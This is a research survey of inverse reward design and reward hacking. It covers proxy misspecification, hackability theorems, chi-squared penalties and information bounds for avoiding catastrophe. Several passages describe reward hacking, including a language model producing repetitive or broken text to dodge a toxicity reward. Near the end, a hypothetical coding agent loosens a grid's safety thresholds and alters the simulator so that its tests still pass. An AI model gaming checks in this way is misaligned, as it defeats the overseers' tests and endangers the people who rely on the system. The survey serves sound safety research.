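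The best reward could also change as the agent improved. Wu and colleagues started training with a reward that gave frequent feedback, then switched after 50 rounds to one that represented the task more faithfully. With hand-written rewards, this raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389 over eight runs, though the runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. With one set of rewards written by a language model, the same schedule raised the score from 0.211 to 0.639, and with another only from 0.145 to 0.207. They concluded that no single schedule suits every set of rewards.

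These are hypotheses about whether a reward will train a particular agent well. Wu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in the grid worlds, judge this by a success score they already have. In IRD, the hypotheses are about what the designer wants, and no such score exists. Both groups' work is therefore closer to Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for a reward that suits a limited agent. A reward that passed the test could still omit lava if the success score omitted it too.

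Two other systems fit rewards to evidence from people. *GRACE* (2025) has a language model write reward functions as programs and revise them to fit an expert's demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is closer to IRD because it treats what a person says as evidence about the reward they have in mind. If someone pushes a robot arm away from an object, the push alone may not show which feature they cared about. QuickLAP uses a language model to infer from the person's remarks which features matter and whether their weights should go up or down, then combines this with the push using Bayes' rule. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, this reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70 percent compared with using physical corrections alone.

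## 2018 to 2023: when the assumed model of the designer is wrong

Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that Alice tends to choose proxies that work well, by her own standards, in a training environment that Rob knows. If she doesn't, or if Rob is mistaken about the environment, IRD can make him confident in the wrong reward.

### Telling aims from mistakes

A poker player holds two kings. The cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so her opponent can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be convinced by his confidence that he has them.

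In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. One possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward, so without an assumption about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function, even after learning what the person would do in every situation. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an agent then does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the maximum possible regret.

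Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as observed. In another, the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does. A program for a realistic explanation needs only a few extra instructions to produce an absurd one, so the absurd explanations are never much longer. They are probably much shorter, because a realistic explanation has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it, since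 nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation.

Reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation of the person's behaviour, about as simple as the realistic one, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. A reward and its opposite can predict the same behaviour from Alice, but they are not interchangeable, because Rob has to act on the one he infers and they call for opposite actions.

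The ambiguity also arises when the behaviour is writing a reward and the planner is the designer model. In the two-route example, Alice's proxy leads the robot over four dirt cells instead of two grass cells. Several descriptions of Alice fit this choice of proxy, including one with a negative β, under which she tends to pick the worst proxies.

| Assumed designer | True reward (dirt, grass, lava) | Probability of a proxy that leads to the dirt route |
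|---|---|---|
| Tends to pick good proxies (β = 1) | (−1, −3, 0) | 0.881 |
| Tends to pick bad proxies (β = −1) | (1, 3, 0) | 0.881 |
| Picks blindly (β = 0) | anything | 0.5 |
| Always writes this proxy | anything | 1 |

A competent designer who dislikes grass and a perverse one who likes it would choose proxies in the same way in every environment, so seeing more of Alice's proxies would never tell Rob which one she is. A designer who always writes this proxy, whatever she wants, fits the evidence best, but if Rob assumes Alice is like that, he learns nothing about what she wants.

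IRD avoids the problem by fixing β at a positive number. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. They hope a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest.

The assumption is easier to defend for designers than for people in general. A designer normally runs the agent, watches it, and changes the reward if something looks wrong, so a designer who reliably picked the worst proxy would be very strange. Researchers can also measure designers' errors by telling people what to aim for, as Ratner and colleagues did when they showed participants the best path. This method still assumes the participants were trying to do what the researchers asked.

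### Which errors matter

In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors in a learner's model of a person are harmless in inverse reinforcement learning, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes noisy choices still finds a reward with the right optimal behaviour if the person's most likely actions are the optimal ones, so a wrong value of β does no harm. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no such error. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of how actions change the world.

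IRD has a similar weakness. If Rob's β is positive but too high or too low, he is too sure or not sure enough about grass in the two-route example, but his beliefs still shift in the right direction. A mistake about the training environment can do more damage. Suppose Rob wrongly believes that Alice also tried her proxy on a map with two routes, one over a dirt cell and a lava cell, the other over seven dirt cells. Her proxy gives lava a weight of zero because she overlooked it, so on that map it would lead over the lava, and Rob assumes that Alice saw this and was satisfied. If he started out thinking that lava weights of 0 and −10 were equally likely, β is 1, and half of the proxies lead to each route, he now puts the probability that lava is harmless at 98 percent.

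A company can guard against this by recording the environments in which its designers ran the agent, but it can't record the ones they only imagined.

### One model for many kinds of evidence

Most of this literature makes the same assumption about people, whatever kind of evidence they provide. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set it out in a general form. A person picks an option c from a set C, and a "grounding" ψ turns each option into a trajectory of the robot. The probability of the choice is

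P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their expected reward.

| Evidence | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two trajectories on offer | itself |
| Demonstration | every possible trajectory | itself |
| Push on a robot arm | every push the person could have given | the planned trajectory, bent smoothly by the push |
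| Off switch | press it or leave it | stopping there or carrying on |
| Proxy reward | every proxy the designer could have written | the behaviour it produces in training |

IRD is the last row. The off switch shows how another kind of evidence can supply information that a proxy leaves out. Suppose Rob is about to cross a lava cell to reach a target worth 4 when Alice switches him off, and that standing still has a reward of 0. If lava is harmless, switching him off gives up 4, and with a β of 1 Alice would do it only 1.8 percent of the time. If lava is worth −10, switching him off avoids a loss of 6, and she would do it 99.8 percent of the time. If Rob thought both equally likely before, he now puts the probability that lava is harmless at 1.8 percent.

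The robot can multiply the likelihoods of independent choices, as it does with separately written proxies, using a separate β for each kind of evidence. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that balances efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They wrote a proxy that worked in two training environments, but many of their 1,371 candidate weightings fitted it. They then improved one of the robot's trajectories and compared two others. With this added evidence, every remaining candidate gave the right trajectory in those environments and in two new ones. In a separate simulation on grid worlds, demonstrations were the best evidence to ask for at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

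They also give a reason for the exponential form. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the probability distributions that match this average, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing else about the errors. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This makes the formula a sensible default when nothing else is known, but real errors may follow a pattern.

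The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. In a comparison it knows the options, but for most other evidence it has to guess them. For example, if Alice switched Rob off because she was going home for the night, her choice had nothing to do with lava. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

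### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. This supports IRD's model of a designer who keeps adjusting a proxy until the agent behaves well in training.

They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid with food and water. As before, the aim was to avoid hunger, and a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Each run lasted 200 steps. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Food and water lay in different corners, which changed each time a participant trained a new agent, and the rewards were supposed to work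 for every layout. The designers of the ten best agents received a bonus.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the submitted rewards had an optimal policy that did as well as possible at the real task. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent did. Booth and colleagues regard this as evidence for IRD, because many proxies were right in some situations and wrong in others. But the difficult layouts were already part of the task. To interpret these proxies correctly, IRD would have to take as its training environment the few layouts each participant had tried, not all the layouts the participant was supposed to consider.

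One participant's reward shows how the distance between food and water matters. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water is only hungry, so it collects 0.5 per step. If it walks to the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which gains it about 5 compared with staying. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, which loses it 0.55 per step compared with staying. If the water is three steps away, the agent loses 1.65 on the walk back and the trip is worthwhile. If the water is nine steps away, it loses 4.95, and on 61 percent of trips it gets thirsty before it reaches the food, so it does better to stay at the water.

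Participants thought aloud while they worked, and 83 percent of them chose rewards by judging how good each state was by itself. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. This systematic error could mislead IRD. One participant correctly rated being neither hungry nor thirsty as the best state and being both as the worst, but also gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry without being thirsty. Under that reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. An IRD agent that planned with the reward would take constant drinking as evidence of what the participant wanted. It would ignore the participant's ranking of the states, because the designer model is based only on the behaviour a proxy produces.

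The choice of learning algorithm complicates the inference further. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They called a final reward overfitted if an earlier one did clearly better with at least one of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted by this measure. The criterion is fairly easy to meet, because "clearly better" meant an average of only four more steps without hunger per 200-step run, and the algorithm could be one the participant had never used. Some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, a participant's early reward averaged about 28 steps without hunger per run, and the final reward averaged 0.2.

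In a larger experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and for each discount factor ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Reward functions that worked well at 0.99 were therefore hardly more likely than the rest to work well at 0.8.

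Rob normally assumes that Alice's proxy produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in training. If she tuned it for an agent that had only partly learned the task, the behaviour she judged was different from what he computes. The definition of IRD allows for this, since the agent model can be any learning algorithm with any settings. But Rob would then have to train an agent for every alternative proxy, which takes far more computation than planning. Booth and colleagues suggest building on IRD with a model of designers' systematic errors, though their evidence about those errors comes from a single small task.

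### Acting and teaching

People who know that a robot is learning from them may behave differently. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether walking on grass is allowed by watching someone walk to a goal. One path goes over grass, and another, otherwise equally good, goes over pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach the goal takes either path with equal probability, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. If grass is not allowed, both people take the pavement.

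The robot sees the person take the pavement. If it began with equal probabilities and assumes that the person is just walking, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one in three. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is not allowed. When grass is allowed and the person is just walking, the person still takes the pavement half the time, and each time the robot becomes certain of something false. Mistaking a teacher for someone just walking only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

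Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this asymmetry holds whenever person and robot share the same payoff. They call a person who simply pursues the goal literal and one who teaches pedagogic. If U(person, robot) is the shared payoff, and the robot is labelled by the kind of person it expects, then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

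The first inequality holds because a robot that expects a pedagogic person is, by definition, the best response to one. The second holds because a pedagogic person is defined as doing at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects a literal one. The third holds because a robot that expects a literal person is the best response to one. Wrongly expecting a literal person is therefore never worse than wrongly expecting a pedagogic one.

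Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them two points. In the literal condition, they earned points only for their own path. In the pedagogic condition, they also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing it. The robot had to infer which of eight reward functions applied. As the theorem predicts, a robot designed for teachers did significantly worse with literal people than a robot designed for literal people did with teachers. More surprisingly, the robot designed for literal people did slightly better than the other robot even with teachers, though not significantly.

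This happened even though the model of teaching came from cognitive science and fitted the participants' behaviour well. Milli and Dragan attribute the result to differences in how much people teach, which do more harm to a robot that relies on teaching than to one that doesn't. Estimating how much each person taught made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about their aims.

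IRD makes the safer assumption that Alice writes the reward for a literal agent. If she instead knows that Rob will make inferences and writes with that in mind, he may miss some of what she meant.

### Two sources that disagree

Multiplying likelihoods works well when the model behind each of them is right. If one is wrong, the product can favour an answer that neither source supports. In an example by Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily and keep giving in to temptation. With some invented likelihoods, and pasta as another possibility, the calculation might look like this:

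| What Alice wants | Likelihood of what she says | Likelihood of what she eats | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.155 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.155 |
| Pasta | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.690 |

Pasta wins because each source counts even more strongly against the other's favourite than against pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a robot in this position to become less certain instead. They assumed that the robot starts with two reward functions, one from each source, and listed four properties that a combined distribution should have.

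The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source has some of the weights right. It should also cover intermediate trade-offs. Suppose one source implies that Alice wants the shortest flight and the other that she wants the cheapest, and the options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. The distribution should then include rewards that favour the $2 and $6 flights, so that the robot asks Alice what she wants. The distribution should also be informative, meaning that if both sources lead to the same behaviour, the combined rewards should too. Finally, it should be balanced, giving roughly equal probability to the behaviour each source leads to.

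Their method, multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), combines behaviours instead of weights:

1. Draw a number b at random between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Plan each one with the first source's reward with probability b, and with the second source's reward otherwise.
3. Use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set, as though one person had produced it.
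4. Repeat these steps to build up a sample of rewards.

The reward found in step 3 produces behaviour whose expected feature counts match the average of the set. These counts always lie between those of the two sources' behaviours. With linear rewards, the true reward of the behaviour must then lie between the true rewards the two sources would earn, so following any reward in the sample is never worse than following the worse source. (The guarantee applies to the slightly random planner that the method assumes.)

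MIRD is informative and balanced, but it can leave out rewards that mix the sources' weights, and some intermediate trade-offs. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates behaviour from every mixture of the weights instead of only the two original rewards. It covers the mixtures and the trade-offs and stays balanced, but it is less informative, because when both original rewards lead to the same behaviour, it preserves that behaviour only if every mixture leads to it too.

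Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough and the dough into either cake or toast, or turn the flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. One source gives 3 for cake and nothing for toast, the other gives 3 for toast and nothing for cake, and both give 1 for pasta. The robot's planner avoids actions that would keep it from doing well under other rewards it considers possible.

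With MIRD, the robot makes dough, because both sources reward something made from it. With MIRD-IF, the robot leaves the flour alone, because one of the mixtures combines one source's zero for cake with the other's zero for toast, which makes pasta the best dish. Making dough is useful if one of the sources is right, while saving the flour is the cautious choice if both are partly wrong, and no method can do both. In another test, where one source's reward was much larger than the other's, the larger reward was least likely to dominate with MIRD and MIRD-IF, though the robot sometimes did nothing.

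MIRD accounts only for disagreement between its two sources, so if both lead to the same bad behaviour, every reward in its sample does too. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each reward in the sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test how well MIRD's distributions help a robot choose questions.

### Inferring a language model's objective

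*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian reward inference to language models. It infers the objective a model learned in training, which may differ from what its designers wanted. If the designers trained the model on a bad proxy, even a perfect audit would recover the proxy.

To know the right answer in advance, they trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they collected one completion from the trained model and one from the original. They treated each pair as a choice in favour of the trained model's completion, using the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues describe for comparisons. The inferred reward is linear in features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text, with a Gaussian prior over its weights.

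Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next. For a model with about a billion parameters, the posterior narrowed with every round and the inferred reward ranked pairs more accurately. They also retrained the original model with each round's posterior mean as the reward. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive or broken-off text. An inferred reward can therefore look plausible but be too uncertain to optimise. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did.

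A narrow posterior can be inaccurate. Bou and colleagues found that inference in rounds gave a far narrower posterior than inference in a single step, but the two could be similarly accurate. When they inferred the objective of an eight-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful, the posterior again narrowed over five rounds, but the inferred reward ranked only 73 percent of pairs correctly, and its predicted probabilities became no more reliable. A posterior also tends to narrow as data accumulate even when the assumed choice rule is wrong.

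They propose using the remaining uncertainty as a warning, and report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the linear model, in which uncertainty about the weights makes the reward more uncertain when a text's features are further from average. The warning should pick out unfamiliar text, but it can't detect errors in the inferred reward for familiar text.

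## 2020 to 2026: how far a wrong proxy reward can lead an agent astray

Rob's regret for driving through the lava was 19.6, and it couldn't have been higher because that map offered only two routes. Later work examines how large such losses can become and what a designer would have to do to prevent them. Most of this work concerns literal agents, but an agent that uses inverse reward design (IRD) also optimises some objective, and much of the work therefore applies to it too.

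### Omissions and shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The robot keeps raising the proxy as far as it can.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that no value can go below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

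| | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Revenue and quality are scarce at first, so shifting resources towards them raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once each passes 5, further shifts lower the true reward, which ends up below its starting value.

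The loss is small here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. It is much larger in an example with two attributes, x and y, that can go negative. Their sum can't exceed 0, the true reward is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and the proxy counts only x. At x = y = 0 the true reward is −2. If the robot raises x to 5 by lowering y to −5, the true reward falls to −148, and at x = 10 and y = −10 it is about −22,000. Each further unit of x adds less to the true reward, and each unit of y given up for it subtracts more.

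Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every incomplete proxy when, for any level u, the feasible states with a true reward of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Optimising any proxy that omits an attribute then eventually brings the true reward down to u or lower, however low u is, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy does not have this effect. With a true reward of x + y, for example, trading y for x would do no harm.

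"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proposes two remedies. The first limits the robot's impact by holding every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true reward. In the recommendation example this is safe but useless, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and quality are as high as the other 2 allow. The robot would also have to avoid changing things that nobody has told it about.

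The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each stage, the designer includes in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most true reward per unit of resource, which at the start are revenue and quality. Once all four values reach 5, the designer switches the system off. This works only if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the designer gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately.

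The remedies work best together. Suppose the proxy includes revenue and diversity, while quality and well-being stay fixed. The robot moves revenue and diversity to 5 each, which raises the true reward from 16 to 18. Switching to a proxy that includes quality and well-being then raises it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pairing the most and least valuable attributes in this way leads to the best possible state, given diminishing returns.

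Hadfield-Menell's thesis presents IRD as a way to implement these remedies, since it can penalise side effects and use a series of proxies as evidence. Suppose an IRD agent allows for a weight of 0 or 1 on each of diversity and well-being, and plans for the worst case compared with the starting state. It would stop at 5 each without any help, because going further loses reward if the weights are 1. If it also considered weights of 10, it would stay at the starting state. But if the agent has no features for diversity and well-being, every reward it considers will omit them, and it will deplete them just as a literal agent would.

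### Proxies that are always safe to improve

A designer might hope for a proxy on which a higher score never means a worse result. Skalse and colleagues define this formally. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are "hackable", relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

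J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so one function may score two policies equally while the other scores one of them higher.

The cleaning robot whose proxy leaves out only the kitchen shows that whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable. But suppose the robot can also act at random, and each room a reward counts is worth 1. Cleaning only the attic, on 60 percent of days, averages 0.6 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen, every day, gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

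Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Their result covers all stationary policies, where the probability of each action depends only on the current state. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions are unhackable on this set and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract states only that one of the functions must be constant, which leaves out the case where both functions rank policies identically. *Correlated Proxies* describes the result as requiring the proxy to be a multiple of the true reward, but potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking.

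The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. When policies can vary slightly in every direction, making a small change of this kind to one policy gives another, and the two rewards disagree about which is better.

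It doesn't help to consider only policies that score within some margin of the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The set of all deterministic policies is finite in these environments, which is why the cleaning robot's proxy was safe before the robot acted at random.

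*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a much smaller set of policies, containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for a proxy repaired with human feedback. It proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable on this set, so if the optimal policy scores higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy, it does at least as well on the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover other policies that training might produce.

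A hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies that an agent would be very unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to solve climate change, even though a policy that did so would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward.

IRD requires much less of a proxy. Alice's proxy only has to produce good behaviour when Rob optimises it in the training environment, so it can still rank many other policies wrongly. But the reward Rob infers is also a proxy, and it too is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as Alice does. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking that policy before deploying it.

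### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* sets a more realistic standard, requiring only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under an ordinary base policy. For instance, a designer who wants to shorten commutes might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, because higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes. In simulation, cars trained on this reward learned to block highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

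Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises a proxy that is correlated with the true reward and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. This excludes cases where the proxy never tracked the designer's aims, and cases where the agent's results are mediocre but still better than the base policy's.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let κ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

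true gain ≥ (1/κ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − κ²) × χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent differs from the base policy in the share of time it spends in each state and on each action. It grows quickly if the agent often does things the base policy rarely does, and the bound doesn't apply if the agent does anything the base policy never does.

Suppose κ is 0.8 and the agent's proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If the agent needed more unusual behaviour to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound is 1.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The remedy is to subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward during training.

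Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probability of each action instead, using a measure called the KL divergence. Over a long task, small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. The experiments compared the two penalties, among others, by their true reward:

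| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on changed actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on changed states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the χ² penalty recovered most of the possible improvement in two of the three tasks. These results are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. The researchers could identify that strength because they knew the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy would not know.

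Much like the training environment in IRD, the base policy marks out the situations in which the proxy can be trusted. The agent can apply the penalty without inferring what Alice wants, but it needs a base policy worth staying close to in the new environment. If the base policy never enters lava, the bound covers only policies that also never enter it, and the same is true of gold. An IRD agent could add the penalty to its inferred reward. If that reward correlated better with the true one than Alice's proxy does, a weaker penalty would be enough.

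### How much a designer would have to specify

Most known cases of reward hacking did little harm, and the designers could usually fix the reward afterwards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this will not last as agents become more capable. It calculates how much information about the true reward a proxy would have to contain to prevent a catastrophe.

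In this model, the true reward gives every outcome a number from −1 to 1. The proxy also depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about. The agent knows its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The "primordial value" is the best expected result of a capable agent that optimises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be far worse, because such an agent would competently rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two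 baselines.

Their main theorem is that, if the agent's expected true reward is at least v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. To find p, take each outcome and ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. The highest of these probabilities is p.

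A lottery shows why p matters. Every outcome gets a random number from 1 to a million, and the agent can bring about only the outcomes with the winning number. The designer has to write the proxy before the draw. The agent will choose whichever outcome with the winning number the proxy scores highest, so the designer has to make a safe outcome score highest for a large share of the million numbers.

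With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are much rarer or particular outcomes are much harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues argue that a coding agent meets these conditions. Describing everything it will observe could take terabytes, and a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome takes far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough.

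The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one from another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward, where p is the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. They argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. That seems doubtful for broad groups. In nearly every environment, an agent could attain some outcome in which the power stays on, even if it could seldom attain a particular one.

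Marklund and colleagues also assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. In IRD, by contrast, Alice fits her proxy to a training environment she knows. In the lottery example, this means she writes the proxy after the draw and needs only one safe outcome at the top, so the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. This helps explain why a proxy can work perfectly in training when its designer has specified very little. A test environment brings a new draw, and Alice's proxy may have a terrible outcome at the top for the new number.

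A literal agent would pursue that outcome. An IRD agent would recognise that Alice chose her proxy for a different environment, but it can't extract more information than she supplied. If it averages its candidates into a single reward and maximises it, the theorem still applies. It would have to do something else, such as ask her or fall back on behaviour known to be harmless.

IRD usually also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, so outcomes are far from independent. With ten features and a thousand possible values for each weight, about 100 bits fully specify the reward. So how much the theorem should worry IRD users depends mostly on whether a short list of features can capture what people want.

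In this model, capability turns a bad proxy into a catastrophe. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent could hardly get a change to the code accepted. A highly capable one could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which would risk a huge blackout.

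They also prove a more hopeful result they call "Goldilocks' Law". There is always a proxy and a level of optimisation that together beat the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. The agent has to stay close to policies that were reasonable before it learned anything about the environment, and some of those policies must turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level, and the gain may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the agent keep learning about the designer's preferences as it acts, an approach their main theorem doesn't cover.

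### When the agent can state the intention

Language models raise a further problem, because they often have a good idea of what people want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid worlds into text and had language models act in them. In some of these worlds, the reward the model observes differs from a hidden reward that represents the designer's intention. In one, which imitates the boat race, the agent earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps.

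GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two cells, even after noting the loop in its reasoning. It averaged 9.4 on the observed reward and 12.7 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 24.1 and 48.4. Since laps earned more of both rewards, GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like poor play than successful cheating.

The prompts also didn't mention the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. It had therefore failed partly because it didn't know the task, but even with this instruction it did much worse than the Thinking version had done without it.

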